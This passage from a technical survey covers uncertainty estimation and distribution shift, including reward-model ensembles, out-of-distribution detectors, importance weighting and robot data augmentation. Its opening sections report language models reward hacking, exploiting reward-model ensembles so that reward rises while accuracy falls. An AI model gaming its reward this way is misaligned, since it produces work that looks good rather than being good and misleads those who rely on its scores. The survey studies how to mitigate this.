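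In each case, all the members rewarded the change. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended this preference far beyond the lengths in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Results were better in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model, and conservative ways of combining the scores prevented reward hacking in best-of-n selection. With reinforcement learning, preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. The preferences in these experiments came from another reward model instead of people, which may explain part of the difference from the other results.

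#### More members and more search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a developer searches for the answer with the highest average score. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all models share and a part $u$ of its own, all independent. With $J$ models, the variance of the average error is

$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

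If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $K$ is the number of answers searched. This bound excludes any error shared by all answers to a question, because shared error does not affect which answer is selected.

With both variances equal to 1 and 32 answers, the limits are:

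| Number of reward models | Variance of the average error | Limit on the excess score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 2.7 |

Going from one model to five helps much more than going from five to 50. Searching over more answers can also undo the benefit. With 1,024 answers, even an unlimited number of models would have a limit of 3.7, the same as one model with 32 answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, in training, the language model converges to one that is optimal for the ensemble's average reward as the ensemble grows, including any shared bias in that reward.

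Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on 320 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. They evaluated the selected answers on 120 of the problems. Averaging the five models' scores overestimated the chosen answer less than using a single model did, and raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than the plain average. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about stronger models.

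In another test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models reduced the variance of the error only as much as 1.5 independent models would have. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The effective number for the four models could be somewhat higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab estimated the errors by comparing the models with another reward model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

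A model trained for long enough can learn to exploit a whole ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics, using the judgements of several models as the reward instead of correct answers. The model's accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator had collapsed in the same way.

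#### Does the choice of method matter?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two were ensembles: one trained several small networks on top of a shared language model, and the other trained several lightweight modifications of the whole model. A third used Monte Carlo dropout. The fourth was Bayesian, but only in the final linear layer. If the language model represents an answer by a list of numbers $z$, this layer's uncertainty is

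$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

This is almost the same formula as for least squares, with $H$ in place of $X^\top X$. $H$ measures how much the representations of the two answers in each training comparison differed in each direction, plus a constant from the prior. The uncertainty is therefore high for answers whose representations point in directions in which the compared answers differed little. If the language model represents a new kind of answer like a familiar one, the uncertainty will stay low.

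The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but one of the ensembles beat it on one training dataset. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already learned, from about 26 million preference comparisons, to score answers. The comparison used a fixed set of answers, so it did not test which method would work best against a language model trained to exploit it.

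## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected before the model errs?

Total entropy and ensemble disagreement both measure how uncertain the predictions are. Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores each input without using the correct answer and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The system can then defer to a person or switch to a fallback. A developer can set the threshold using only familiar inputs, for instance so that 5% of them cause false alarms.

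Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which here measures how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

### Four kinds of score

| Score | What the developer keeps from training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Only the network | Unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies confidently |
| Distance between features | Average features of each class and their covariance | Unfamiliar inputs that the network represents like familiar ones |
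| Likelihood under a generative model | A second network that models the inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that are simpler than the training data |
| Stability under small changes | Only the network | Wrong predictions that survive the changes |

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those for which the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is low. This takes no extra computation because the classifier already produces that probability. But ReLU networks can be very confident far from the training data, so this method misses some of the strangest inputs. It also wrongly flags familiar inputs that are merely difficult, such as a bus half hidden behind a truck.

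#### Distance between features

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, from which the last layer calculates the logits. To measure distance, the developer runs the training images through the finished network and records the average features $\mu_k$ of each class $k$, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around these averages. For a new input with features $h(x)$, the score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

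$$M(x) = \min_k\,\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. Suppose there are two features and one class, with its average at (0, 0). Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

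| Features of the new input | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | (4 + 4 − 7.2) / 0.19 = 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | (4 + 4 + 7.2) / 0.19 = 80 |

If the training features are normally distributed, about 12% of them are farther from the centre than the first input, and almost none are farther than the second. Each feature of the second input is ordinary by itself, but the combination is new, as with darkness and unlit headlights. The formula is related to least squares, where the prediction variance is $\sigma^2/n$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input from the centre of the data.

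For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, storing the class averages and the covariance matrix takes only about six million numbers. A related score uses the distance to the nearest training examples instead, which can require storing the features of more than a million images.

Both versions depend on the features the network learned in training. If the training task didn't require the network to represent whether the road is wet, it may give wet and dry roads nearly the same features, and then no distance between features can separate them. A later section describes robot monitors that use the same kind of distance.

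### Why generative models can prefer unfamiliar images

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. Many generative models can calculate the probability density, or *likelihood*, of a new image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that using low likelihood to identify unfamiliar images can fail badly.

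Researchers trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then calculated the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood and each pixel has three dimensions, one per colour.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
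| Animals and vehicles | Animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model gave images of house numbers a density around $2^{3300}$ times higher than it gave new images of animals and vehicles, the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher densities to images of animals and vehicles.

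A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a generative model has learned that each of $d$ pixel values follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $s^2$. If new images have the same mean but variance $v$, their average log-likelihood is

$$-\frac d2\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{d\,v}{2s^2}.$$

The likelihood rises as the variance $v$ falls. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their variance is 11% to 21% smaller, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow and confirmed one of its predictions by making images greyer, which raised their likelihood. The formula is an approximation and does not strictly apply to the other models, although they behaved similarly. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as most common for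 data that are "simpler" than the training set. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood in the 2018 experiments.

A model trained to give its own data high density can give other data even higher density, because in many dimensions the region of highest density can contain very few samples. With $d = 3072$ and $s = 1$ in the simple model, the squared distance of a training image from the centre averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, so nearly all training images lie in a thin shell. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around the centre is so small that practically no training image falls there.

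Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compared the likelihood of new inputs with the usual range for familiar ones and flagged likelihoods that were unusually high as well as unusually low. This test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed. It cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihood falls within the usual range. For example, a Glow model trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR-10 images only a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet test images, which leaves such a test only a small difference to detect.

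### When does stability tell more than confidence?

The fourth kind of score measures whether the prediction changes when the input is altered slightly. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how stable the confidence is.

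On unaltered images, the consistency score was worse than plain confidence at finding a classifier's mistakes. Its AUROC averaged 0.819 across 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh's explanation starts from the *margin* $\gamma$, the gap between the two largest logits. Suppose a change to the image moves the logits by $\Delta$. The label can flip only if some rival class gains at least $\gamma$ on the leading class, so

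$$\gamma \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{rival}} - \Delta_{\text{leading}} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

If the leading logit exceeds its rival by a margin of 4, lowering it by 1 and raising the rival by 1 does not flip the label. Whether the label flips depends on the margin, which the network's ordinary output already contains, and on how the logits move. Stability therefore adds information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. Among unaltered images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

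The result was different on images with added noise, which distorted the confidence itself. There, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful change, and by itself it reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes when the image is blurred was probably caused by the noise. But developers need to expect this kind of shift to get the benefit. When Kalita and Singh used labelled examples of other corruptions, such as blur and fog, to learn how to combine consistency with confidence, the combination was no better than confidence alone on noisy images.

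They also tested whether the scores could separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar images and from *adversarial* images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 14 networks.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.370 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.723 |
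| Consistency | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Confidence did worse than chance on adversarial images because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. Consistency did much better, but against an attacker who did not know about the detector. When Kalita and Singh simulated an attacker who knew about it and made somewhat larger alterations, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the network's prediction, compared with 98% of the earlier ones.

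Wrong predictions can also be stable. On a set of retinal scans, one network was right 63% of the time, yet on average 91% of its labels stayed the same after each change. Label shift was part of the reason. One disease made up 8% of the training scans and 25% of the test scans, and the network detected only 12% of the test scans with that disease. Its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. Across the networks tested on the retinal scans, correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

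### Near and far shifts

Detectors do much better on inputs that differ greatly from the training data (*far* shifts) than on similar ones (*near* shifts). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, its AUROC was 0.9997 for handwritten digits but 0.842 for CIFAR-10, which also contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The detector in *DUO* (2026) uses an image generator but does not rely on likelihood alone. It had the best average AUROC in a comparison on near shifts, at 0.835, compared with 0.794 for the runner-up.

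A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 can still miss most unfamiliar images. At a threshold that let 95% of familiar images through, the CLIP detector also let through 60% of the CIFAR-10 images. If a system received 10,000 images, 100 of them from CIFAR-10 and the rest familiar, the detector would correctly flag 40, miss the other 60, and raise 495 false alarms. If the 100 unfamiliar images were handwritten digits instead, it would miss almost none, but it would still raise five times as many false alarms as correct ones.

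In the largest recent comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The unfamiliar images fell into four groups: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic (such as simulated sensor failures). The choice of group explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, and near shifts were the hardest to detect. This result is partly circular on ImageNet, because the standard division into near and far reflects how hard the images are to detect, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out. The division for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 depends on similarity, so the CLIP results above don't have this problem.

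Another 21% of the variance came from the combination of detector and training method. Some detectors worked very well on networks trained in the original way and much worse on others, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on the original kind. Detection was sometimes worse with a more accurate classifier. One network trained with automatically chosen image alterations had an accuracy of 77.5% and an average AUROC of 0.895 over all detectors, while another trained with a newer recipe had an accuracy of 80.9% but an average AUROC of 0.743. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, which some newer recipes use, squeezes the features together, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

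These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned some detectors on a validation set that included unfamiliar images. A developer who has only one dataset can do something similar by leaving some classes out of training and using them as unfamiliar inputs, as Valdenegro-Toro suggests. This prepares the detector for new classes but not for other changes, such as fog or a different camera.

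### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag some inputs that the model handles correctly and miss some that it gets wrong. For example, a robot can still work correctly in a room with a new wall colour, and a classifier can make mistakes on images that are just like its training data.

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much detectors' performance differs between the two tasks. The table gives AUROC for three detectors. The first uses confidence, the second uses the distance to the nearest training examples, and the third, GRAM, compares correlations between features in many layers with those in the training data.

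| Detector | Unfamiliar vs. familiar and correctly classified | Unfamiliar vs. familiar but misclassified | Correctly classified vs. misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest training examples | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The GRAM score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether the classifier gets the familiar ones right or wrong, but it is no better than chance at detecting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. The classifier's confidence detects those mistakes fairly well but often doesn't separate them from unfamiliar images. A system that has to detect both unfamiliar images and mistakes on familiar ones therefore needs both kinds of score.

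#### Hospital records

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) gave an early warning about relying on detectors, based on intensive care data. Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of a patient's records whether the patient would die in hospital, using two American datasets: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many. They then tested whether uncertainty estimates from single neural networks, ensembles and Bayesian neural networks could identify unfamiliar patients, and compared these with two simple models of the inputs themselves.

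In the first test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. For most of the uncertainty estimates, detection got harder as the factor grew, although more extreme values should be easier to detect. AUROC fell well below 0.5, meaning the models were more certain about the corrupted records than about the real ones. The researchers attribute this to networks being highly confident in large regions that contain no training data. The two models of the inputs and two of the more unusual Bayesian and ensemble methods did not have this problem.

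The second test left groups of patients out of training and brought them back afterwards. In MIMIC-III, no method recognised any group as unfamiliar except newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. The models did barely better than chance at recognising emergency admissions, which mattered because their predictions for these patients were also worse. The AUROC for predicting death was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most of the networks on ordinary test patients.

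The reverse happened when the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other. The records in the two datasets hardly overlapped, yet the model still predicted deaths well. An alarm would have correctly flagged the test data as unfamiliar, but the warning would have been unnecessary.

### Measuring whether the unfamiliar part matters

A robot that stops whenever it sees a new wall colour isn't very useful. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, therefore measure how much an unfamiliar image affects collision predictions. Their method replaces the image with several familiar-looking versions and checks whether the predictions for these versions agree.

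It uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks trained only on familiar images. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over 32 numbers, $z$, and the decoder turns such numbers back into an image. For an unfamiliar image $x^*$, the method works as follows:

1. The encoder produces a distribution over $z$, and the program draws several values from it.
2. The decoder turns each value into an image $x$, which usually looks like a training image because the decoder has never learned to produce anything else.
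3. A separate network, with weights $w$ drawn from an ensemble or an approximate posterior, predicts from each image when the robot will collide if it carries out its planned steering $A$.
4. The program calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predicted times to collision. The robot asks a person for help if $\mu - \beta\sigma$ is less than two seconds, where $\beta$ sets how cautious it is.

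With $\beta = 2$ and an average prediction of five seconds, the robot drives on if the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds but asks for help if it is 2 seconds. If the decoded images differ only in wall colour, the predictions should agree. If some of them contain an obstacle and others don't, the predictions will vary. In mathematical terms, the method approximates

$$p(y\mid x^*,A) = \iiint p(y\mid x,A,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid x^*)\;dw\,dx\,dz,$$

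where $y$ is the collision and $D$ is the training data.

#### The assumption of shared factors

The method assumes that the same underlying factors, such as the positions of walls and obstacles, produce both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that an encoder trained on familiar images can recover those factors from unfamiliar ones. This is plausible for a new wall colour but less so for a new kind of object.

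McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out features that hardly varied in training and the decoder to replace them with something from the training data. This helps if the feature removed is the colour of the ceiling. But if the encoder filtered out an unfamiliar obstacle, every decoded image could show an empty corridor, and all the predictions would then be of a clear path. The researchers also acknowledge that the encoder may be unreliable on unfamiliar images and that the method has no formal guarantee.

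#### Simulated and real cars

In the first simulation, a small car gathered data from 30,000 short motions in each of three environments. The test environment had the same layout but different textures on the walls and floors. Adding the VAE improved all of the collision predictors tested. Using the VAE's likelihood alone to decide when to ask for help did far worse than any other method.

In the second simulation, the test environment contained traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. The VAE helped mainly when the car drove unassisted most of the time. In an example run, uncertainty was low in the familiar environment and rose when a cone came into view, so the encoder did not simply remove the cones.

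In the real-world test, McAllister and colleagues trained the models on 53,018 motions of a remote-controlled car in one building and tested them on 29,138 motions in another building with different corridors, floors and walls. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted for a given share of time that the car drove itself. The bootstrap ensemble consists of networks each trained on a different random resample of the data.

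| Method | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Single network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single network with VAE | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with VAE | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Bootstrap ensemble with VAE | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

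The VAE helped most with dropout at 50% autonomy, where it cut the share of crashes not averted from 18.0% to 11.1%. It improved the ensemble by less than two points at that level and worsened it by about one point at 90%. The table has no error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance. At 90% autonomy, using an ensemble instead of a single network made a difference of 14.5 points, much more than adding the VAE to either. The calculation assumes that a person asked for help always prevents the crash.

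Likelihood did worse than asking for help at random, which would avert roughly half the crashes at 50% autonomy. The likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably, so this score could barely detect the change of building. The overlap doesn't explain why the result was below chance. That may be because plain wall fills the camera image when a car is about to hit a wall, and simple images tend to have a high likelihood.

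### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a pure concept shift

All four scores depend only on the input and on models trained beforehand. A pure concept shift, such as the swap of "cat" and "dog" labels, leaves $P(x)$ unchanged. Any such score $S$ then has the same distribution before and after the shift, so for every threshold $t$,

$$P_{\text{after}}\big(S(X) > t\big) = P_{\text{before}}\big(S(X) > t\big).$$

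If a shift leaves the distribution of individual inputs unchanged, a detector that uses only the input raises alarms exactly as often as before, and its AUROC is 0.5. Ensemble disagreement has the same limit, and so does any statistic calculated from a whole batch of inputs if the batch's joint distribution is also unchanged.

Suppose a hospital introduces a treatment that starts on the third day and saves many patients who would have died. A model that uses only data from the first 48 hours now predicts risks that are too high. Its inputs are the same kinds of records as before, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the problem.

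Many real concept shifts also change the inputs. A new variant of a disease may alter both the symptoms and the risk of death. A detector might flag the change in symptoms, but it would do so whether or not the risk had changed.

Detecting the change in risk requires some true outcomes from after the shift, though not always many. Suppose a classifier's error rate is normally 5%, and someone checks 50 randomly chosen predictions each week. An alarm set to sound at seven or more errors would sound by mistake in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 20%, the alarm would have about a 90% chance of sounding in the first week. In the hospital example, outcomes are known only when patients leave or die, so some patients would get wrong predictions before anyone could notice.

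## Can training be changed to reduce confident errors?

Flagging an unfamiliar input does not improve the model's prediction. Developers can also change how the model is trained, either to improve its predictions after a distribution shift or to lower its confidence where it is likely to be wrong.

| Change to training | What it mainly improves | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Predictions and confidence | Examples of every condition in deployment, and how common each will be |
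| Worst-group training | Predictions and confidence in the worst group | Examples labelled by group |
| Data augmentation | Predictions | A way to alter examples and still know the correct output |
| Training for low confidence | Confidence | Unfamiliar inputs to train on |
| Calibration-preserving fine-tuning | Confidence | A validation set |
| Training for forecastable failures | Forecasts of the worst failures, and often the failures themselves | Very large sets of tasks |
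| Uncertainty penalty in a learned simulator | A robot's actions | Recorded robot data and a well-chosen penalty |

### Importance weighting

Suppose a developer has 990 labelled daytime images and 10 night-time ones, but expects the car to drive equally often by day and by night. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 1,000 images, so the night-time images get only 1% of the weight. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each image by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

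The derivation takes one step. Let $q(x)$ be the probability density of an input in training and $p(x)$ its density in deployment. Under covariate shift, the relation between input and correct output stays the same, so the expected loss $\ell(x)$ of a model at a given input is the same in both settings. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ turns the expected loss in deployment into an average over the training distribution:

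$$\int p(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

In the example, each day image has a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and each night image has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of day images and 40% of night images, the unweighted average error is 2.4%. The weighted average is 21%, which is the error rate in deployment.

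The disadvantage is that half of this estimate now depends on ten images. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect the accuracy of weighted training to the effective sample size, which for weighted data is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{990\times 0.505^2 + 10\times 50^2} \approx 40.$$

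The 1,000 weighted images therefore provide about as much information as 40 images drawn from the deployment distribution. The estimated error rate of 21% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the night images.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes ways to stabilise importance weights, such as raising them to a power between 0 and 1.

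| Power | Day weight | Night weight | Night's share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 9% | 600 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 0.51 | 50 | 50% | 40 |

A lower power reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developer does not know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the outcomes are.

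Developers also usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment inputs, whereas the developer in the example knows how common each of the two kinds of image will be. Estimating the weights gets harder as the inputs become more detailed. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding input features can never increase the effective share of the sample. If ten independent features each reduced it to 80%, together they would reduce it to 11%. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend removing features before weighting, but this could also remove information that the model needs.

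#### When the training data have no night images

If there are no night images, $q(x)$ is zero at night and the weight is 0.5/0, which is undefined. More daytime data would not help. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that missing coverage makes the answer impossible to identify, not just noisy. Without further assumptions, the developer can only bound it. A classifier with a 2% error rate by day could have any error rate from 0% to 100% at night, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%.

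Thin coverage is a greater problem for sequences of actions, because a sequence's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the step weights are independent and their squares average 1.1, weighting a single step leaves an effective sample 91% as large as the actual one. But over 100 steps, the average squared weight grows to $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, so about 14,000 recorded drives would give an effective sample of only one.

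#### Why the weights can lose their effect

Importance weighting can also have little effect on a deep network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that the weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded if the network could classify all the training examples correctly. Weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading. The weights also made little difference in its test of covariate shift, although the researchers suspect their data were unsuitable for that test.

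Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the usual loss function. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over its rival, in logits. When $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 50 changes it to

$$50\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-3.9)}.$$

Giving night images a weight of 50 has the same effect as subtracting 3.9 from their lead. This matters when leads are around 2 but much less once training has raised them to 40. With a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$, where $m$ is the lead, the weighted loss is $50/m$. A night image then needs 50 times the lead of a day image to have the same loss, however long training continues. Wang and Chatterji found that losses of this kind restored the effect of the weights. However, these losses cannot add information about the night that the ten night images do not contain.

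### Worst-group training

A developer may have labelled examples of day and night without knowing how common each will be in deployment. *Worst-group training* minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_h\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } h \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

Suppose model A is wrong on 2% of day images and 40% of night images, while model B is wrong on 5% and 15%. On data that are 99% daytime, A has the lower average error, 2.4% compared with 5.1%, so ordinary training selects A. Worst-group training selects B, because 15% is lower than 40%. B's overall error rate cannot exceed 15% for any mixture of day and night images, because it is a weighted average of 5% and 15%. B makes fewer errors than A if more than about 11% of images are taken at night.

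This protection covers changes in the groups' proportions, but not changes within the groups. If all the night images came from dry nights, the night group's loss would not reflect performance on wet ones. A group missing from the data has no loss to minimise, and a network can memorise a group of ten images without learning to recognise others like them. The developer also has to know which groups matter. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, mention related methods that give more weight to the highest losses. Some of these do not need group labels, but some of the highest losses may come from mislabelled images.

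### Data augmentation for robots

*Data augmentation* creates new training examples by altering existing ones. Unlike weighting, it can add conditions missing from the original data, if the developer knows how the correct output should change.

In *RageVLA* (2026), Singh and Kanjilal apply it to the simulated robot arm of the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO has 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks, all with nearly the same layout. To create a new demonstration, a program moves and rotates the objects, then calculates how the gripper should move:

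$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{gripper}}.$$

Each $T$ is a position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new scene. The last two factors give the gripper's position relative to the object in the original demonstration, and the first factor transfers it to the new scene. If a bowl moves 20 centimetres to the left and turns by 90 degrees, the grasping movement shifts and turns with it. The program runs each new demonstration in simulation and keeps it only if the task succeeds. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and used a language model to paraphrase the instructions. They trained on 132,610 demonstrations in total.

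They also changed the policy's input. A separate network finds the objects in the camera image, and the policy receives a list of them with their positions.

The table compares the average success rates of RageVLA and π0.5 over the four suites of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark on which several earlier models almost always failed once objects had moved. The scores for π0.5, which learned from the original demonstrations, come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

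| Change | Varied in the new data? | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swap places | Yes, by random placement | 21% | 59% |
| Different room or table | Yes | 53% | 86% |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Different task | Only by moving known tasks to new scenes | 1% | 52% |
| Different appearance of objects | No | 96% | 72% |

RageVLA did much better when the layout or surroundings changed, but worse when the objects looked different. Singh and Kanjilal attribute this weakness to the lack of new colours and textures in the training data. The object finder may also contribute, because it recognises only the kinds of object in LIBERO.

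The comparison on different tasks is unfair to π0.5 because some leaderboard runs may have given the robot the old instruction while checking for the new goal. In another evaluation, which used the new instruction, π0.5 had a 26% success rate, about half of RageVLA's.

RageVLA also tolerated larger movements. When the target object was 28 centimetres from its usual place along one axis of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. At the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in only 49.5% of attempts, though 10% of the attempts there were impossible for any policy.

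The robot relies heavily on its list of objects. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in the list without changing the camera images, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. An error in locating an object could make the robot reach to the wrong place. The object finder calculates positions from the camera's known location, so an unannounced camera change would probably cause such errors. LIBERO-PRO does not test this.

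All these results come from simulation and a single training run, and they do not separate the effect of the new data from that of the object list. Singh and Kanjilal measured success but not confidence, so it is unknown whether RageVLA's confidence could be used to predict its remaining failures.

### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Developers often cannot create correctly labelled examples of every condition. They can still train a classifier to have low confidence on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data, proposed a way to do this with noise:

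1. Generate noise images, half from random pixel values and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blur them.
2. Alter each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Train the network to lower its highest class probability on the altered noise, while it also learns to classify the real images as usual.

The training is *adversarial* because its second step searches for nearby images on which the network is still confident. The table gives average confidence for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.10.

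| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on plain noise | Trained on adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
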